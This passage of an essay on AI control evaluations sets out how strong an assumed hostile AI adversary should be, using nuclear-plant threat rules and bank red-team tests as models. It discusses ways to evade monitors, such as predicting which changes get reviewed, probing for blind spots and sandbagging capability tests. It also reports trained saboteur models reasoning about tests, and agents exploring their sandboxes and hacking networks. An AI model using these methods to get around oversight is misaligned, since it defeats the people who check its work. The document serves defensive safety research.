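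After 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated its description of the attack that nuclear plants must be able to repel. The resulting rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), defines that attack by what private security forces "should reasonably have to defend" against, rather than by what is most likely or what would be worst. Plants do not have to repel attacks from the air or attacks by an enemy of the United States. The NRC adopted the second exclusion in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on Florida in mind. Even the well-documented attacks of 11 September did not settle how strong a credible adversary is. Members of the public asked why the rule did not require plants to face at least 19 attackers, the number involved that day. The NRC replied that an official US report had counted four separate hijackings, though it acknowledged that the FBI had counted one act by four teams.

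The description then sets the limits for force-on-force drills, in which a professional team mounts mock attacks on a working plant. The attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest group of equipment whose loss would release radiation. They may use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring a drill every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

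Winning a mock attack gives a nuclear plant evidence about attackers of the described strength, but it doesn't show how close the plant came to losing or how it would fare against a slightly larger group. The NRC has approved one way to find out. A drill typically includes three mock attacks, and a plant that clearly wins the first two can volunteer to face attackers stronger than the design basis threat. The weakness of this approach is that plants can decline. A control evaluation could similarly start with the strongest credible adversary and, if the safeguards hold, add powers one at a time until the safeguards fail. The company would learn how much margin it has without treating the eventual failure as a reason to scrap the safeguards.

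The description may soon matter even more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would let owners show that the design basis attackers could not cause a serious release at their reactor. An owner who showed this without counting on guards or other active measures would be exempt from the rest of the main physical-security rule. If the assumed attackers were too weak, the plant could lose all its guards, and no drill would reveal the mistake. The proposal also replaces "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout, on the grounds that the two are equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

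Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), says the clear aim of the changes is to save owners money. The NRC will also stop leading the drills by 2028 and instead observe while the plants run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An NRC official said in that article that this would add realism, because owners know their sites better than the agency does. It also gives owners a conflict of interest. The agency will still pick the targets, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that it will keep the power to approve scenarios.

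### How the NRC chose its attackers

The Government Accountability Office examined how the NRC had strengthened the design basis threat in April 2003. The NRC's threat analysts began with intelligence on who had used each weapon or tactic, how often, against what kind of target, and whether in a stable country or a war zone. They set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells and rejected a larger number, reasoning that a bigger group would be easier to detect before it attacked. The auditors called this process generally logical and well defined.

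In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the violent insider. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. They kept the insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s.

The NRC's commissioners, who had the final vote, removed that weapon and another that the analysts had recommended. The evidence for including the two was fairly strong. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the commissioners' changes gave no reason for this. The commissioners also allowed plants to treat a violent insider as less likely if they screened and monitored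 their staff.

Accounts differ on whether the industry's objections caused the changes. NRC officials attributed them to further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The auditors concluded only that the process created the appearance of changes based on what the industry considered feasible. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the review detailed "inappropriate influence".

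The final bomb matched the industry's, which looks bad, but the analysts said that terrorists had rarely used anything larger, and they did not give in to the industry on everything. A comparison with the Department of Energy is more troubling. Its officials worked from similar intelligence about attacks on comparable sites, yet their list included weapons that the NRC's analysts had removed from theirs, so different intelligence probably does not explain the gap. Nobody outside the agency can tell how much of it came from honest disagreement and how much from the industry's objections, because the NRC, to save time, had the same analysts study the intelligence and hear the objections at the same time.

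The auditors recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private force cannot reasonably defend against. NRC officials said they would separate the two jobs in future but objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

One commissioner had suggested a better way to handle an attacker that some sites cannot resist, which was for the NRC to put the larger bomb in the description and exempt the plants without enough land. The description would then remain accurate, and everyone with access to it could see which plants fell short. An AI company could likewise describe what a hostile assistant could credibly do, and separately list the powers it has decided not to defend against, with reasons. If it instead deletes those powers from the description, the red team will never use them,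 and managers may take the null result as good news.

### Describing an attacker in an AI test

AI companies tend to describe their adversaries loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected every description of a human attacker that twelve developers' safety policies gave for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some policies used phrases such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. With a description like that, a tester can decide whether five attempts at a task or a hundred would be realistic.

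Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The taxonomy covers people who misuse a model rather than hostile models, so the table's last column adds a rough counterpart for the insurance company's assistant.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Counterpart for a hostile assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Achieves what experts thought impossible | Skill at coding and planning |
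| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Knowledge of the company's systems |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Number of copies, and whether they can coordinate |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Accounts, tools and connections |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Computing budget |
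| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | How long it can pursue one plan |

An adversary can be strong in one attribute and weak in another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with real expertise, months of patience and almost no money. Another is a criminal group of five that has better tools and more money but knows little about its targets and works on a timescale of days. Both might count as "moderately capable", but Zhang would test how well the model helps the researcher plan and how well it fills gaps in the group's knowledge.

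The proposal's main practical measure is tiered elicitation, in which testers match their elicitation effort to the attacker's technical tier. For an attacker in the lowest tier, they might only try prompts that get around the model's refusals. For an expert, they might also retrain the model, build software around it and search systematically for better prompts. Zhang wants evaluators to register the attacker's profile before the test so that they cannot choose a convenient adversary after seeing the results. Without a registered profile, two laboratories might also test against different adversaries but report what looks like the same measurement.

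The tiers are less exact than they look. Zhang puts the graduate researcher in the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own models, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the first tier. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, yet its tier is for attackers who own and control theirs. Zhang checks the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria but doesn't report testing whether different evaluators would classify the same attacker the same way. Without such a test, a registered profile still leaves some room to choose a convenient adversary, though much less than a label like "well-resourced" does.

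### Matching the red team's powers to the model's measured abilities

Korbak and colleagues (2025) proposed that a control red team's powers should match what the model has been shown able to do. This is attractive because judgments about which adversaries are credible would then be based on measurements. If tests showed that the insurance company's assistant could not plan across separate sessions, the company would not have to defend against an assistant that could.

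The difficulty, which Barnett and Thiergart raised, is that a failed capability test does not show that the model lacks the ability. A model can fail because its computing budget is too small, and Zhang cites work by UK AISI in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could produce more text. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clear answers to such questions might soon be difficult or impossible to get.

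Small errors add up when a company withholds several powers. Imagine that it starts with a 30% chance that the model has some ability, and that its test would detect the ability 70% of the time if it were there. After a negative result, the chance that the model has it anyway is:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

If the company withholds five powers from the red team based on five such results, and the errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that the real model has at least one of them. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since poor elicitation would affect all five tests, so the tests are more likely to miss several powers at once.

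The method is also somewhat circular, because a hostile model would have a reason to fail the capability tests that determine how strong an attacker its overseers prepare for.

These measurements are still useful. The red team should clearly have any ability the model has demonstrated. If the model fails a test for an ability, that is a good reason to withhold it from the red team only if the testers made a serious effort and the same test has detected the ability in other models known to have it. Otherwise the company should probably grant the ability, unless defending against it would be very expensive, in which case it belongs on the list of powers left undefended. Permissions are simpler, because the company decides which accounts and files the assistant gets and can check them directly.

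The measurements also go out of date. A new version of the model, better tools or a larger computing budget could each add an ability that was missing when the company ran its tests. The NRC has a similar problem, though its adversary changes more slowly. Its analysts review the threat twice a year, and it keeps details such as specific weapons in separate documents that it can update without rewriting the regulation. Even so, between the late 1970s and 2006 it revised the design basis threat only twice, first after the World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant in 1993, and again after September 2001. A company that replaces its model every few months would do better to put an expiry date on the list of measured abilities and to give the red team some abilities that the next version is likely to have.

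## What the red team and the defenders are allowed to know

Anyone who describes an assumed adversary has to decide what it knows. In the insurance company's tests, extra knowledge alone took the red team from no successes in fifty attempts to eight. An evaluator can grant or withhold three sorts of knowledge:

- How the safeguards work, such as the monitor's instructions and how suspicious a change must look before an engineer sees it.
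- What normal activity looks like, such as the size and style of the assistant's usual changes.
- When and how anyone is watching, such as whether engineers check every change or only some, and whether the whole exercise is a test.

In the company's second test, the red team saw a month of the monitor's verdicts, which showed both how the monitor behaves and what ordinary changes look like. The red team may have won by understanding the monitor or by making its attacks look like ordinary changes, and the company would need a different fix for each.

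Knowing which changes will be checked can matter more to an attacker than anything else it knows. Suppose engineers check a random 90% of changes and catch 95% of the harmful ones they check. An attacker that can't predict the checks has a 14.5% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) of getting a harmful change through. If it can predict them, it can wait for an unchecked change and always succeed, even without knowing how the engineers judge the changes they read.

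### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret. Many clerks and officers have to know how a cipher works, so the enemy will eventually capture a manual or someone who has read one. Replacing the whole system is much harder than changing a key, which an army can do in minutes.

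Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also assumed in 1949 that the enemy knows the system. Shannon considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because people should expect others to discover how their systems work. Shannon answered the objection that codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face by counting that uncertainty as part of the key. If a codebreaker can't tell which of eight equally likely ciphers is in use, the key is in effect log₂ 8 = 3 bits longer, and an exhaustive search takes eight times as long. A 128-bit key multiplies the search by 2¹²⁸, so the benefit of hiding the design is negligible compared with that of a good key.

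Most AI safeguards have nothing like a key, which makes the case for secrecy stronger. A codebreaker can work on an intercepted message for years without alerting anyone, but an assistant that doesn't know how its monitor works has to learn by trial and error, and each trial could expose it. If it needs twenty trial changes to find a blind spot, and each has an independent 10% chance of alerting an engineer, its chance of going unnoticed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An evaluation in which the red team already knows the blind spot wouldn't measure this benefit of secrecy.

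However, the benefit of secrecy disappears if the monitor's instructions leak, and the company might not notice the leak. One solution is to test the safeguards both with the instructions hidden from the red team and with them revealed. If the two tests are otherwise alike, the difference between the red team's success rates is an estimate of how much protection depends on secrecy. The company can then decide whether it trusts itself to keep the instructions secret.

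The random draw that decides which changes engineers check is the closest thing to a key in the company's safeguards. The company can easily redo the draw every day, and an attacker that knows everything else still can't predict it. It would be reasonable to tell the red team that engineers check 90% of changes, but not which ones.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

Penetration testers call a test black-box if they start with only what an outsider could find, white-box if they get the designs and source code, and grey-box if they get something in between. For AI models, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms by access to the model. Black-box evaluators can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box evaluators also get limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities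 it assigns to possible next words. White-box evaluators can examine and alter all its internal calculations.

Terms like "white-box" can mislead in a control evaluation, which involves both a model and its safeguards. A red team could have white-box access to the model that carries out its attacks but know nothing about the monitor, so an evaluator should say which of the two the red team has that access to.

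The choice between black-box and white-box testing is usually a trade between realism and coverage. Black-box testers are in much the same position as an outside attacker, but they spend much of their time discovering things they could have read in a document, and they may never reach the weakest part of the system. White-box testers can examine more in the same time, though some of what they find may be out of a real attacker's reach. But an assistant that works inside the company every day already has some inside knowledge, so for this kind of attacker a black-box test may be less realistic as well as less thorough.

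When a company wants both kinds of test, the order matters because people can't forget what they have learned. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that testers usually attack from outside a network before they test from inside it, since inside knowledge would make the outside test less valid. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Anthropic, raises the same problem with human auditors, who can't repeat a test once they know the answer, whereas AI auditors can start afresh each time.

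### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues write about outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, since a company can be generous with one and strict with another. They propose three access levels, partly to clarify what the EU's Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about its safeguards | When it might suit |
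|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | What the safeguards are, how the filters are built and how well they perform | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including retraining on the evaluators' own data | The same as AL1 | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, including full access to the filters | Also the filters' thresholds, the safety data and internal access rules | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

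At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators would learn how the filters are built, because they have to judge whether the safeguards work. AL1 is described as "minimal information", which is not quite right for safeguards, since the paper elsewhere classes this disclosure as "substantial". So even AL1 gives evaluators more information than the insurance company's first red team had.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access miss fewer dangers, because they can use methods other than asking questions, and raise fewer false alarms, because they can repeat tests and put odd results in context. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of filters and ways round them could help attackers if leaked, but think companies can probably manage this risk with measures such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

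The claim about missed dangers is plausible, since evaluators can always ignore an extra tool. The claim about false alarms is harder to accept without evidence, because evaluators with more material to search have more chances to find something that looks suspicious.

### Auditing games

Some of the best evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team hides something in a model and others look for it. The searchers are like a control red team looking for a weakness, except that the game's referee knows what was hidden.

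In a 2025 game at Anthropic, described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know this searched for the hidden objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This fits the view that access helps, but only one team lacked it. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the game could not show which mattered more.

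Later work suggests that seeing inside a model may not be the main advantage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue, and needed no access to the internals. None of the white-box tools did as well. One that altered the model's internals to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

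None of these tools gave the investigator the training data, so the result does not rule out that the data was decisive in 2025. A more capable investigator might also get more out of the white-box tools.

Information can also narrow a search too much. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of earlier automated tests of the same model, its success rate fell to 30.9%. In runs where it read the summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas taken from them. A control red team given detailed information about the monitor could likewise attack the weaknesses it was told about and overlook a simpler one.

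Which fact auditors know can matter more than how many they know. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They wrote test prompts for five levels of auditor knowledge. With a fixed set of prompts, auditors who knew which politician the model favoured, but not what triggered the behaviour, detected it in up to 17% of attempts, while auditors who knew the trigger never detected it.

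Auditors who knew both had such an exact idea of the behaviour they were looking for that they could draw it out of a model that had never learned it. In automated audits at that level, the smallest trained model showed the behaviour 40% of the time, but the same model without the training gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. This counts against the claim that more information always reduces false alarms. Lamerton and Roger could spot the problem only because they had also tested untrained models.

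Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that giving AI auditors extra material could raise or lower the scores in an audit. The auditors looked for reward hacking, which here means faking a solution to an impossible coding task, and AI judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditors a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and model. For another pairing, records of the model's past behaviour raised it from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise came from a short description of the benchmark that had produced the records, and it did not recur when the researchers framed the behaviour differently. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied.

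*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic that tested access and false alarms together. A red team produced five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately did worse on tests than they could. It also gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team could question the models and look at their internals but not train them. It judged only one model correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for use.

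The blue team then got permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example revealed the sandbagger the team had recommended, and training also helped the team clear a harmless model it had wrongly flagged. But the team had no time to train the other sandbagger on the task where it was underperforming, so it lost confidence in its correct verdict and missed that model. The team's score rose to only two out of five.

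The referee in this game also barred the blue team from comparing the five models with one another or trying to work out which public models they came from, because real evaluators with a single unknown model would have no such clues.

A control evaluator can't assume that a better-informed red team is a stronger one. Comparing the informed team's results with an uninformed team's would test this, and Athalye and colleagues used the same check on image classifiers.

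### What the defenders know

Defenders can also know too much. In a well-known case, the US Department of Energy's inspector general investigated a drill at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons (*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties*, 2004).

On 26 June 2003 the plant's guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. Two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before, though they denied that this affected what they did. The inspectors watched the simulations and found that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

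Current and former guards also told the inspectors that leaks went back to the mid-1980s. They described colleagues learning in advance which building and wall the attackers would target, and parking trucks where they would provide cover. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees whom the guards accused denied it. The two said they trained guards on the most vulnerable areas, which the drills also targeted, so an outsider could mistake this training for a leak. Their explanation is fair, but it doesn't account for the simulations.

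A red team's failure is much less informative when the defenders were forewarned. Suppose a leak cut the well-matched red team's success rates to 20% against weak safeguards and 5% against sound ones. A red team loss would then lower the chance that the safeguards were weak from 50% to only 46%, not to 10%. The Y-12 manager noticed the problem by comparing the result with a prediction. Control evaluators could likewise write down, before the test begins, how many attacks they expect to succeed.

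It is difficult to keep a test secret from defenders, because they are often the only people who know enough to check that it is realistic. In August 2012, a month after intruders had broken into the Y-12 plant, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test for guards in a guard's patrol vehicle. The inspector general's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had emailed the test and its answers to "trusted agents", insiders who see material in advance so that they can check it. One of these agents, who worked for the company that ran the plant, passed the test to a manager at the guards' own firm, and it then spread as a training aid. Officials said that government staff at the site often lacked the detailed knowledge to review such a test.

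The engineers who built the insurance company's monitor are in a similar position, because they can best judge whether the test system resembles the real one, but their own work is under test. They could check the test system before the red team chooses its attacks and learn nothing about the attacks until the test is over. Military referees have also controlled what each side can see. In Millennium Challenge 2002, for example, Paul Van Riper led the opposing force without access to the US side's data.

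Even knowing that a test is happening can change how defenders behave, and so change the result. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish overt tests, which the technical staff know about, from covert ones, which only senior managers know about. Covert tests show everyday security better because the staff are not on alert. They also cost more, since the testers have to work slowly to stay hidden, and they usually uncover only the most basic weaknesses.

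Knowing about the test may especially affect people who review an AI assistant's work. If the red team submits fifty harmful changes in a week, an engineer who knows about the test will read every change expecting an attack. In ordinary use, that engineer might go years without seeing one. A fairer test would spread a few harmful changes over several months of ordinary work, with a trusted manager ready to stop any that reviewers missed.

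### What a real model could find out

Giving the red team the monitor's instructions may be realistic even if nobody would show a real model its safeguards, because a model with access to files and tools might discover them itself. UK AISI tested this in April 2026, in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* The researchers put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and told it to discover what it could about how and why they were running it.

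The agent identified the institute by name from network settings and security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username, and it used its own configuration files to work out how the institute routed and authenticated its requests. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that the institute had trained, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. After each round the researchers tried to close the gaps, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in an evaluation.

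This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. The researchers told the agent to explore, so the experiment shows what an agent can find out, not what it would look for unprompted. The agent learned about its surroundings, but the results don't include a monitor's instructions or a reviewer's schedule. A company may be able to hide those by keeping them on a separate system instead of in the assistant's own code repository.

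A model may also try to work out whether anyone is watching. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company. When one of them received an unauthorised order to release another model, it considered obeying to cause a security incident. It refused after reasoning that the order might be a test, and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. This evidence is a single transcript from a model trained to do harm.

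For decades, malicious software has often checked for signs of an analyst's test system and acted harmlessly if it found any. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) describe this behavior and argue that agents could do something similar, and that every tool an agent receives is also a way to investigate its surroundings. They recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. Removing every clue is unlikely to work because, as UK AISI points out, an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

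Aonzo and colleagues also suggest treating an assistant's search for its monitor's instructions as a warning sign. Keeping the instructions secret therefore has some value even if the assistant eventually finds them, because the company may notice it looking.

The insurance company could settle much of what the red team should know by running UK AISI's experiment on itself. The company would tell a copy of the assistant to find out everything it could about the monitor, the engineers and their schedule, then give the red team whatever the copy found. If the copy found nothing, the company would have only a weak reason to withhold the information, as with any failed capability test. The random draw that decides which changes engineers check is easier to protect, as long as the company runs it on a system the assistant can't reach.

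## Tools, access, time and computing budget

A red team that knows everything about the safeguards may still lack the tools or the time to beat them. Penetration testers often avoid this problem with an assumed-breach test, in which the client gives them a foothold in the system, such as an ordinary employee's account, and they see how far they can get from there. The client doesn't learn whether an outsider could have broken in, but the testers can spend all their time on what an intruder could do once inside.

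Assuming a breach loses very little realism when the attacker is an AI assistant. The insurance company has already given its assistant an account, a copy of the code and permission to propose changes, so there is no break-in to test. A realistic control evaluation can start the red team with exactly those permissions. It is harder to decide what to do when the red team gets stuck partway.

### Leg-ups in tests of European banks

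European bank regulators have a framework called TIBER-EU for red-team tests of banks and other financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) published it in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025, according to an ECB guide from November 2025. Testers attack a firm's live systems using the methods of real attackers who might target it. A small control team inside the firm runs the test without the defenders' knowledge.

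EU law now requires some financial firms to carry out tests of this kind. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), mirror TIBER-EU, though authorities can exempt a firm if its risks do not justify a test.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides an attack into three phases: getting in, moving through the firm's systems, and carrying out the attacker's aim before getting out. The red team tries to reach agreed targets, called flags, in at least three scenarios, which together threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's services and data. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, which is long for a penetration test but short for a determined attacker, who may prepare for months and has no legal or ethical limits.

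A leg-up makes up some of the difference. If the red team runs out of time for a phase, or the firm's defences stop it, the control team can give it what it needs to start on the next flag, usually access to a system or network, or information about a target. Both the control team and the test manager, an official from the authority overseeing the test, must approve the leg-up, and it is logged.

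Most leg-ups follow a schedule. Before the test, the red team writes a plan listing each expected route, the leg-ups it might need, and a deadline for each. If the red team misses a deadline, the control team provides the leg-up. The control team has to prepare each one in advance, because creating a new account in a hurry could delay the test or alert the defenders. The red team can also ask for help outside the plan, with the same two approvals.

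The size of a leg-up is mostly a matter of judgment. In *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, the security firm mnemonic complains that TIBER and its national versions often don't explain when or how to use leg-ups. It advises giving the smallest one that will work and documenting it rigorously. If a team has failed to get into a bank's network, access to one employee's laptop would let it continue. An administrator's account would also let it skip most of the second phase, so the bank would lose evidence about two phases instead of one.

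The framework has a useful rule that any information the firm volunteers to the testers' intelligence provider must be something an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have obtained. The same rule would suit leg-ups in control evaluations. The red team could be given a page of the monitor's instructions that the assistant could eventually have found, but not the result of the daily draw that determines which changes engineers check.

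If the defenders in a TIBER-EU test catch the red team beyond doubt, the control team can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the red team and the defenders can work together on a limited exercise for the remaining weeks, if the test manager approves it beforehand. Nobody passes or fails the test, which probably makes leg-ups easier to accept, since a bank that could fail would have a reason to refuse them.

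### What a test with leg-ups can prove

The chance of a bad outcome is the product of the chances of getting through each phase:

P(bad outcome) = P(in) × P(through, given in) × P(out, given in and through)

Giving a red team a leg-up into the network guarantees that it gets in. Suppose a real attacker has a 5% chance of getting in, then a 60% chance of moving through the network and a 50% chance of finishing the attack. The whole attack would succeed 1.5% of the time, but a red team that always starts inside would succeed 30% of the time. A bank that reported 30% as its risk of a successful attack would overstate the risk twentyfold. The 30% is still a fair estimate of an attacker's chance of success once inside.

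The red team's work before the leg-up is still evidence about how difficult entry is, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the team needed help. Twelve weeks of skilled attempts that the defences stopped are some evidence that entry is difficult, whereas a team that spent its time on another scenario and never seriously tried to get in has provided almost none. The log should record why the team received access as well as when, so that later readers can tell these cases apart.

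Unless red teams get help getting past the early phases of an attack, the later phases can go almost untested. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and did not complete the attack. UK AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Moving the model past the office network would have tested this ability directly.

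The insurance company could have the same problem if its monitor blocked 48 of 50 harmful changes and engineers caught the other two. With only two cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the engineers' miss rate would be 78%. If the referee instead sent all 50 changes to the engineers as though the monitor had passed them, and the engineers caught them all, the limit would fall to about 6%.

That 6% could be misleading, however. A change that really gets past the monitor is likely to be subtler than one it would have blocked, and engineers who catch fifty crude attacks might miss a subtle one. The referee could reduce this problem by passing along the changes the monitor rated least suspicious. A leg-up can also make later defences look weaker than they are, because a red team that is given a working account skips the break-in, which may have set off alarms and left traces for the defenders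 to follow.

### The Zero Energy network

In December 2026 UK AISI reported a test in which a setup error gave the attackers a head start. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in, unlike the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

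*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network of three separately administered groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no account on the company's systems. Its task was to take control of the research group by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. It received no help beyond this objective.

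GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs give a lower 95% limit of 78% on the success rate, so chance is not a serious worry here. The test conditions matter far more, and each one rules out only some conclusions.

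| Condition | Conclusion that survives | Conclusion that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | The models have the skills to do this | Someone using the public versions could do it |
| Automated protection, but no security staff or incident response | Strong settings and automated tools did not stop the models | A company with people watching would also have lost |
| Router error that exposed internal services | From that position, the models could take over the research group | The models could have got in through the outward-facing machines |
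| One Windows protection off, and updates from before September 2026 | The models could beat this configuration | The models could beat a fully protected and updated one |
| A single, narrow goal | The models could gain administrative control | The models could quietly steal data or stay hidden for months |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | The models could beat a compact, well-designed network | The models would do equally well at a typical company |

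The last condition could make the test harder or easier than real life. Real companies have employees to deceive and forgotten old machines to exploit, and Zero Energy had neither. But most companies rely on cloud services that work quite differently from anything in the test.

The lack of security staff matters especially because the attacks took so long. If staff had a 5% chance of catching the intruder each hour, a run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, and one of GPT-6 Astra's about 11%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the same detection rate, a run of that length would have a 76% chance of going unnoticed. Two models that look equally successful against an undefended network could differ a lot against a defended one. A model that knew people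 were watching might also work more quietly and more slowly.

The router error let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. This amounted to help that nobody had approved. Because the models had it from the start, there were no earlier failed attempts from which to judge how hard entry was.

How much the error matters depends on the assumed adversary. It removed one of the main obstacles for an outside hacker. But an AI agent that a company has installed on its own network may be able to reach internal services anyway, so the unintended starting position could be quite realistic for that attacker. The importance of the disabled safeguards also depends on the adversary. UK AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, including with some filters off and sometimes with open internet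 access, to find out what they can do. A control evaluation assumes a hostile model, which would not refuse its own plan, although separate filters that check its outputs might still hinder it.

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and never won, so the head start from the router error was not enough by itself. If every model had succeeded, that error might have explained all the wins. The finding that the newer models are much stronger holds in all six conditions.

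The test provides less evidence about defences, because it used only one network. UK AISI did not run the models against a network that also had responders, or one without the router error, so we don't know which missing protection would have changed the result. The test also does not provide a q0, the chance of winning against sound safeguards. It does show that models can now do original security research on internal systems without help, so a company planning a control evaluation should give that ability to a red team that plays a comparable model.

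### How computing budgets change the result

How much effort a red team can spend is part of its freedom, though evaluators often treat it as a practical detail. For an AI agent, the main measure of effort is how many tokens, or fragments of text, it may process before the test ends, and this cap may decide whether the agent succeeds.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. If UK AISI had capped runs at that median, about six would have failed, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens. The reported success rate would then have been about 50% instead of 100%, with the same model and network.

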